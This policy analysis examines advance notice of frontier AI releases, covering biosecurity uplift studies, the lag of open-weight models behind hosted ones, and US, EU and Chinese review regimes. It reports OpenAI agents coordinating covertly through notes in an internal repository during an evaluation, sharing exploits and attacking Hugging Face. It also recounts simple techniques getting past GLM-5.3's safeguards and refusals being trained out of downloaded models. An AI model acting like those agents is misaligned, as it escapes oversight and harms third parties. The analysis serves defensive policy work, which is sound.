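Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this stage a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

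Screening software has relied largely on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss AI-designed sequences that look different but work in much the same way. Software makers can respond with updates, which makes screening the one part of biological defence that resembles patching. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently updated programs on AI-designed sequences. Two detected the sequences reliably even in short fragments, and further upgrades improved the other two.

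A month's notice could be quite useful to a company that already screens orders. Government testers could privately tell it which kinds of disguise a new model is good at. The company could then test its software against them, have people review more of the doubtful orders and ask new customers for more proof of identity. These steps would delay some researchers, but the company could relax them later.

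Advance notice of a model release does nothing about DNA synthesis companies that don't screen orders. A new American policy requires screening only in federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds support for a legal requirement in both parties and in the industry, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. American rules could spread screening abroad if foreign companies had to follow them to sell in the United States.

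*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The funder hopes that more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, and it wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep outsiders from learning which companies might let an order through. Any warning before a model's release should therefore be confidential, since a public one could reveal the weakest companies.

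### How much models help novices

The urgency of these preparations depends on how much models help untrained people. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. However, answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, and studies of the two have produced very different results.

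*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of such assistance. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All had the internet, and about half also had leading models with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

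Nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before failing.

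The usual explanation for the low success rate is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice also contributed. They examined the notebooks of participants who had access to models for one of the tasks. In the trial's original count, 56 of these participants had chosen suitable materials, but only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

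That figure may be too high, because the people who chose correctly could also have been better in the laboratory. More worryingly, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak defence, since the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

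Models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

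Studies of attack planning fall in between. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had people with minimal scientific training write plans with and without a model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection compared it with the existing Kimi K3 in a small planning trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

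The evidence suggests that models help novices a lot with the thinking but, at least in 2025, helped them little with the practical work. No comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models seems to be public. It is also unclear how much uplift would be alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold improvement.

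A 30-day review can't answer the question either. The Active Site trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out 180 days after the laboratory work ended. Testers with less time have to use question sets instead, and Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks in these sets are no longer informative. The hardest tasks are still informative, and recent models have improved most on those.

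### Which governments test for biological risk

The threshold for the American 30-day review is based only on cyber capability, and the order's text in the Federal Register does not mention biology.

CAISI and AISI have both tested models' biological capabilities before release. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas, including biology. Neither institute seems to have published biology results for the models released this autumn, so it is hard to tell how thorough the current tests are or whether they cover every major model.

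The EU relies mainly on developers to evaluate biological risks. Its Code of Practice requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission does not seem to have announced a biological evaluation of its own.

### What a month can buy

If officials get the model itself at the start of the month, they can use the time fairly well. In the first week, testers could run their existing biology tests, including on a version without safeguards. In the second week, the developer could fix weak refusals while officials privately warned DNA companies and checked stocks of vaccines and drugs for the diseases the model can give the most information about. That would leave two weeks to test the fixes and, if they failed, to ask the developer to delay the release.

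All of this makes it harder for someone to use the model to start an outbreak, but it does almost nothing to protect people once one has begun. Vaccines, surveillance and universal DNA screening take so long to put in place that governments have to pay for them without waiting for notice of any particular model. Much of this work would also protect people against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if models turned out to help attackers less than many experts fear.

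## Why notice matters more for open-weight models

Strengthening a model's safeguards is the quickest biological defence, but it works only while the developer controls the model. If testers had missed the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could still have corrected them after the release. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want the faulty one can keep using it.

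### What remains possible after release

Testing before release usually lasts only days, so officials often learn of a danger after the public has the model. Officials could force Fable 5 offline three days after launch only because Anthropic controlled the servers. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, officials could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the controls that developers permanently lose when they publish a model's parameters. The table compares what developers can do after each kind of release.

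| Measure after release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen refusals | The developer can update the model for everyone | Users can keep the old version or train the refusals away |
| Filter requests and monitor accounts | The developer can check every request | Only companies that host the model for others can do this |
| Ban a user | The developer can close the account | A ban has no effect on someone with a copy |
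| Withdraw the model | The developer can do it within hours | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies remain |

Any measure that depends on controlling an open-weight model has to come before its release, including any attempt to persuade the developer not to publish it. Software repairs can continue after release, but attackers will already have the model.

Testing an open-weight model properly also takes longer. Testers of a hosted model mainly need to know how well its safeguards hold, but people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI (2026) notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Testers should therefore assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They also need to find out what an attacker could achieve by training the model further, which means doing some of that training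 themselves. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release, so the same work would have taken up most of a 30-day review.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is probably harder to reverse than a trained refusal. But they have to decide this before training, so a review in the month before release comes too late. The EU's notification can arrive early enough for officials to suggest it, though the developer does not have to agree.

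Hosted releases do some permanent damage too. Attackers keep any working exploits the model has already written, and rivals can copy some of its abilities through distillation. But the damage grows the longer the model stays available, so withdrawing the model quickly still limits it.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The argument would matter less if open-weight models were several years behind hosted ones, because defenders would have had years of experience with similar models before anyone could download one. Evaluators usually measure the gap as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the earliest hosted model that scored as well.

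UK AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

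The most recent estimate is slightly longer. On October 16, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as well as hosted models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

For general ability, Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90% confidence interval as 7 to 11 points. Epoch's average in October 2025 was three months. CAISI tends to find larger gaps. It matched GLM-5.2 with a hosted model from six months earlier, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months,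 according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Gap in cyber ability | Gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | – | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | – | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | About 6 months |
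| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | – |

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. However, UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

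The gap measures how long open-weight models took to reach a level that hosted models had already passed. It doesn't predict when they will catch up with the best hosted model of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, the same as a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month figure couldn't show how long the remaining nine points would take. UK AISI gives a similar warning about the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

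### A hosted release as an early warning

Open-weight models usually follow hosted ones, so the release of a hosted model is also an early sign that anyone may soon be able to download something similar. UK AISI calls the gap between the two a "preparation time" for defenders.

Mythos Preview is the first good test of this. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 143 days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), concludes that models with similar hacking ability "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

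Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had only partly caught up. In the developer's own figures, reported in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, slightly above Fable 5's 83.8, but was behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch's gap of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with hosted models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. So defenders had 143 days before an open-weight model could find flaws about as well, and probably longer before one could exploit them equally well.

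The next table applies the earlier repair estimate to warnings of different lengths. The estimate allows three weeks to find a flaw and write the fix. The columns show two repair speeds, in which organisations fix half of the remaining systems every 43 days or, as in healthcare, every 244 days.

| Length of warning | Still exposed, 43-day rate | Still exposed, 244-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the full American review) | 86% | 97% |
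| 122 days (a gap of four months) | 20% | 75% |
| 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 14% | 71% |
| 213 days (a gap of seven months) | 5% | 58% |

Real organisations would do worse, but the comparison still shows that a gap of several months helps defenders far more than a 30-day review can, if they start when the hosted model appears. Giving officials the hosted model 30 days earlier would extend the 143 days to 173 and reduce the share exposed at the faster rate only from 14% to 9%.

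But a hosted release is a much vaguer warning than notice of a particular model. Officials don't learn which company will publish a comparable open-weight model, when it will do so or what safeguards the model will have.

Officials also get no such warning if an open-weight model reaches a dangerous ability first. This could happen if open-weight models caught up with hosted ones, if an open-weight developer specialised in a neglected field, or if the hosted developers kept their best models in-house and told nobody. Notice of the open-weight model itself would then give officials their only chance to test it and ask the developer to reconsider.

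### Who can run the largest models

Some people find open-weight releases less worrying because the strongest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at the common compression of half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. The smaller GLM-5.3 still needs at least 217 gigabytes, Cornelißen reports, many times what an ordinary laptop has.

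This is weak protection, because attackers can rent the hardware. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the hosted models it used for comparison. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 of computing each.

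That experiment also shows that releasing many fixes in a hurry can increase the danger until users install them, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Software makers therefore need enough lead time before an open-weight release to write and deliver their fixes.

Companies that host AI models can watch for abuse and close accounts, which gives them some control over attackers who use their services. Attackers can avoid that control by renting servers and installing an open-weight model themselves. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private use makes a weaker open-weight model more dangerous than a stronger hosted one. Criminals could run teams of hacking agents without any developer watching them.

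The hardware barrier doesn't last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from up to a year earlier. For some months, the largest models may be too big for casual criminals to run, but their size won't stop a well-funded group from running them on release day.

### What defenders gain

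Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital or government office can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, and adapt it to its own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wants advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying under a few companies' control.

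This argument is strongest for countries outside the United States. In June, the US government sent a letter that cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models. Nobody can recall a model that a defender has already downloaded, so an ally may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that it can count on.

Defenders can't use the model as quickly as attackers can. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If so, giving both sides the same model on the same day favours the attackers at first, even if defenders benefit more in the long run.

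This is a good argument for delaying publication until after defenders have had access, but a poor one for banning open-weight models. The developer could first run the model on its own servers for selected defenders, then publish the parameters once the most important fixes had reached users. Because the developer can stop the release only before it publishes the parameters, this hosted stage is more valuable for an open-weight model than for one that will stay hosted.

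### The American exclusion

The American review framework completed in August doesn't apply to open-weight models. Axios reported that the text also bars interpreting the framework as restricting open models after their release.

The White House doesn't seem to have explained the exclusion publicly. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House would focus the reviews on leading products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It noted that open models did not yet match those products, and that the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China.

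A gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is a poor reason to exempt all open-weight models. The framework already uses a test of hacking skill, so weak open-weight models would fall below the threshold anyway. The exemption affects only open-weight models strong enough to qualify, which are the ones officials most need to see early.

The framework also relies on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers have little reason to offer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for their models. This is a better reason, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Nvidia, which care about their relations with Washington.

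Competition may better explain the exclusion. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies, though the officials who wrote it presumably did not want that.

The exclusion may be temporary. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal report *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Xinhua (2026), summarising the American press, reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. No decision to extend the framework seems to have become public by early December, though the administration could have changed the unpublished text without announcing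 it.

The US government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. Axios lists an official warning against using them, trade restrictions on their developers, and a rule that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they host them. These measures could protect American users from a faulty or compromised model, but they would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading a Chinese model and using it to attack an American hospital.

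### The EU's rules for open weights

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold have the same duties to notify the Commission and manage risks as they would for a hosted model. The Act excuses developers of freely licensed open models from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because enforcing the rules may be harder after release.

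However, several leading open-weight models of the past year were probably too small for this duty to apply. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, each roughly half the threshold of 10^25. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are much larger and may have passed it. The Commission can designate a smaller model itself, but doing so after the parameters are public is too late to control who gets them.

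The rules on modified models don't close this gap. Training the refusals out of a downloaded model takes very little computation, far less than the third of the original amount that would require a new notification. The Commission is therefore unlikely to hear from whoever does it, so it has to consider the unsafeguarded version when the original developer notifies it.

The Code of Practice lets a signatory send its report on a model's risks as late as the day of release. This is a larger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because people could download thousands of copies before an official finishes reading the report.

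## Frontier releases that no notice arrangement reaches

The EU's rules can apply to a large Chinese open-weight model, but American and British officials depend on developers' cooperation before a release, and no Chinese developer has publicly offered them that. The Western arrangements also do not reliably cover smaller American companies, developers that decline to take part, or models never released outside the company that built them.

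### Who falls outside

The American review relies on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source put it to Axios. The source added that "China doesn't care about that." The framework also excludes open-weight models, which are most of what the leading Chinese companies publish. All five of CAISI's testing agreements are with American developers.

Britain's AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. It has had to wait until Chinese models were publicly available to test them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the first Chinese model to get its own AISI assessment, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

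The EU has the strongest claim on paper, because the AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But some of the leading Chinese models were probably too small to require notification, and no Chinese company is among the Code of Practice signatories that Soares listed. The Commission has not published its list, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba has ever notified it of a model.

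Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials explained the framework, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller American companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

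Leaving these small companies out probably hurts them more than it hurts officials, since few can afford to train a model near the frontier. The exception is a company that downloads a strong open-weight model and trains it further for hacking. That takes far less money, and officials would have no particular reason to watch such a company.

No developer seems to have publicly refused an American review, but the government doesn't publish the names of participants, so a refusal could easily stay private. Meta comes closest to a known case. It did not sign the EU's Code and was not among CAISI's five partners in May, though it attended the White House meeting on the framework in August. Meta must still notify the Commission despite refusing the Code, whereas a company that skips the American review is not required to give the federal government any other notice.

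### Models that stay in-house

A rule that times notice by the release date cannot cover a model that its developer never releases, and it applies late to other models. OpenAI's agents are the best example. Nolan reported that at a security conference in August, two of the company's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model got stuck on their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

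The public learned of OpenAI's role on July 21, about eleven weeks after the first notes. The unreleased model may have been an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. If so, a full 30-day review before release would have started on August 4, after the agents had attacked another company.

Nolan reads the framework's limits on employee access as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the limits would restrict internal use for at most 30 days, and possibly only after months of unrestricted use.

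European law has a gap here too. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model does not count as placed on the market if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to help design its successor might argue that the older model meets these conditions. The Commission could reply that the successor is a product and the older model was essential to it.

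### Three Chinese releases

The table shows how quickly Western institutes published assessments of three Chinese models in 2026.

| Model | First release | Official assessment published | Days | Public sign that Western officials knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | May 1 (CAISI) | 7 | Yes, about two months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16 | July 17 (CAISI) | 31 | None |
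| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16, hosted only | July 23 (CAISI and UK AISI) | 7 | None before the hosted release, then 11 days' warning of the weights |

American officials knew details of DeepSeek V4's training before its release. In February, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the company was not supposed to have. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters, whose report Arab News carried, expected the model "as soon as next week". It appeared about two months later (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*).

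The official described the hardware and DeepSeek's likely use of distillation, but not how well the model could hack. American chipmakers might have known more, since they usually get new models early to make sure the models run well. But DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks with this model and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

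After the release, CAISI (2026) could download V4 and run it on rented chips without asking anyone. It judged V4 level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier, although the gap had appeared to be about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. V4 solved 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI also combined its tests into a single score, on which V4 got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time.

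The GLM-5.2 assessment took much longer. CAISI finished it on July 8 and published it nine days later, so almost a third of the delay came after testing ended.

Moonshot released a hosted version of Kimi K3 first and promised the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that deadline. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, but never managed the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from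 attempting any of these attacks.

Testing this quickly limited the evaluation. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall cyber score for the model rests on a single benchmark. They still had four days in which they could have asked Moonshot to hold back the weights, but there is no public sign that they did. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights.

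Both summer reports appeared after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public assessments. Either the pause had ended by mid-July or it did not cover Chinese models.

Z.ai went further than Moonshot with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No Western rule required the delay, and Z.ai can drop the practice whenever it likes. A seven-day assessment would fit inside such a delay and leave a week, enough time to warn defenders but not to write and distribute most fixes.

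### What Beijing learns first

In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public has to file with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Many companies make two filings, one for the generative model and another under an older requirement for algorithms that could influence public opinion, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

Tech Jacks Solutions lists what goes into each. For the algorithm filing, the company describes how the algorithm turns inputs into outputs, what data it was trained on and how the company assessed its security. For the model filing, which covers models a company has built or substantially reworked, it submits:

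- an application form and a security self-assessment
- its list of filtered keywords
- the questions it used to test the model, including ones the model should refuse
- its rules for labelling training data

The algorithm filing takes two to five months or more. A company that only connects to another company's filed model can use a simpler registration. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The CAC can take unfiled services offline, and app stores must check an app's compliance before listing it.

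ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement among scholars about whether this amounts to permission. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now just register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan found that regulators had treated the algorithm registry more like a licensing regime by withholding their acceptance. If Sheehan's description still holds, a new hosted service in China faces something close to an approval requirement, and officials learn of it months before launch.

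The documents also suggest that the main concern is forbidden content. Officials can use keyword lists and refusal questions to check whether a chatbot will discuss banned political topics, but not whether the model can hack into a power company. The Chinese government may therefore get earlier notice of a new service than the US government does, without learning much about the dangers that worry Western governments.

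Downloadable weights appear to fall outside the system, because the rules cover services offered to the public in China and a company that only posts weights for download is not running a service. However, Moonshot and Z.ai also run their own chatbots. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, both companies were on the CAC's first consolidated list. The CAC may learn of a model through the chatbot before the weights are released, though it is unclear whether a company has to file again for every new version.

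This may change. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging plan under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. China's Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the talks covered some unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. So Chinese officials already hear about some models informally before release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found no decision or published rule at that stage.

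Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, expects that Beijing could control a dangerous model with few additions to its existing rules. That is plausible for hosted services, but Beijing would have to extend the rules substantially to cover model weights.

A Chinese review of open weights would help Western defenders if it delayed or stopped dangerous releases. If the strongest models stayed inside China, criminals elsewhere could not download them, but neither could CAISI or AISI, and the Chinese state could use a model that Western officials had never tested.

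### Intelligence, chips and fast tests

Without notice, Western governments have to find out about models in other ways, such as through intelligence. In the V4 case, officials correctly identified the hardware and probably the location, but the release date they expected was off by two months. They also refused to say how they knew. Such intelligence is of little use to a bank or hospital that isn't allowed to see it, especially if it doesn't cover what the model can do.

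Tracking chips and data centres gives a rough idea of how large a training run is, much as the EU's notification does. It works best for very large clusters, but some Chinese models need few chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, implies that a 90-day training run would need only about 1,900 chips of the type in the EU example above, which had a cluster of 100,000.

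The chips may not be in China either. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used clusters in Thailand. Chips abroad are harder to track, but the United States has more influence over a data centre in Thailand than over one in Inner Mongolia. Chinese laboratories are also adapting their work to domestic chips, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes, and American export records don't cover those chips.

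Distillation might also give some warning of a release, because it requires sending a hosted model a great many questions, which the model's developer may notice. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Kimi K3 appeared, and was offline for about half of them, so any such warning would have been short.

Testing after release is the most dependable substitute for advance notice, because anyone can download published weights without permission. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours. It says all the earlier American assessments came weeks or months late, which overstates the delay for the V4 report, published after a week. Three days leaves time for little beyond existing tests, so a short first report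 followed by a fuller one would make sense. The institutes did call their Kimi K3 assessment preliminary.

Limited staff and computing power only partly explain why these reports are slow. A former State Department official recalls in a Just Security article that government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them, a delay that more money would not have shortened. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a solid testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

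Agreements between governments could help them share the work of assessing models. The United States, Britain and eight other governments already share testing methods through an international network, and Just Security's article proposes adding regular joint assessments like the one of Kimi K3. CNAS suggests monthly meetings of close allies. These measures would help allies learn from one another faster after a release, but they would not make a Chinese company disclose a model earlier. Only Beijing could arrange that, and no agreement between China and the United States to warn each other of new models seems to be public.

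Access to Western customers offers some leverage in the meantime. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, should have to pass safety tests before companies can sell it in the United States. Moonshot has some reason to care about such sales, because Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first, presumably so that Moonshot can charge. Under such a rule, a developer that wanted US customers on launch day would have to submit its model beforehand. A developer could still publish the weights without submitting the model, and criminals would download them whether or not it had been tested.

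### Whether the gaps make notice pointless

Critics argue that notice with this many exceptions burdens the companies that cooperate without reducing the danger, since an attacker can use a model that no government reviewed. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported. If notice slowed those companies down, rivals outside the framework would have more time to catch up.

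The main reply is that those companies build the most capable models, so what officials learn from them is an early warning about the Chinese models that follow some months later.

CNAS reasonably objects to measuring danger by a model's distance from the frontier, because a model that trails the frontier may still be able to do serious harm. Kimi K3 was well behind and still completed the simulated network attack once. But this objection is a reason to act on the earlier warning and doesn't make that warning less useful. This reply would fail if an uncovered developer reached a dangerous ability first, as nearly happened with GLM-5.3 in August.

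Internal use is a harder problem for defenders of notice. At any time, the most capable model is probably one that its developer has not released, so notice tied to release misses the models it is supposed to be good at covering. Giving notice when a developer's staff begin to use a model widely would fix much of this. Officials would then have heard about Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before any partner had it.

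## Waiting periods before market entry in other fields

No American law makes AI developers wait a fixed time before releasing a model. Several other industries have had such waiting periods for about fifty years, and federal agencies publish a good deal of data on how well they work. Four are useful comparisons for a 30-day AI review: those for large mergers, new chemicals, the first tests of a drug on people, and medical devices that resemble a product already on sale.

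A merger or drug trial can go ahead after 30 days if officials say nothing, so these are waiting periods in the strict sense. New chemicals and devices require approval, and the 90 days usually given for them is a deadline for the agency. A company that has heard nothing by then must keep waiting. The device entries in the table are approximate.

| | What the company files | Official period | If officials say nothing | How often they intervene | How long it really takes |
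|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Data on the deal, the industry and both businesses | 30 days | The deal can close | In-depth investigation of 2.1% of deals (2025) | 30 days for most, often around a year for the hardest |
| First human drug trials | Animal safety results, manufacturing data and a trial plan | 30 days | The trial can start | 664 holds a year, including on trials already under way (2017–2021) | 30 days, after about a year of preparation |
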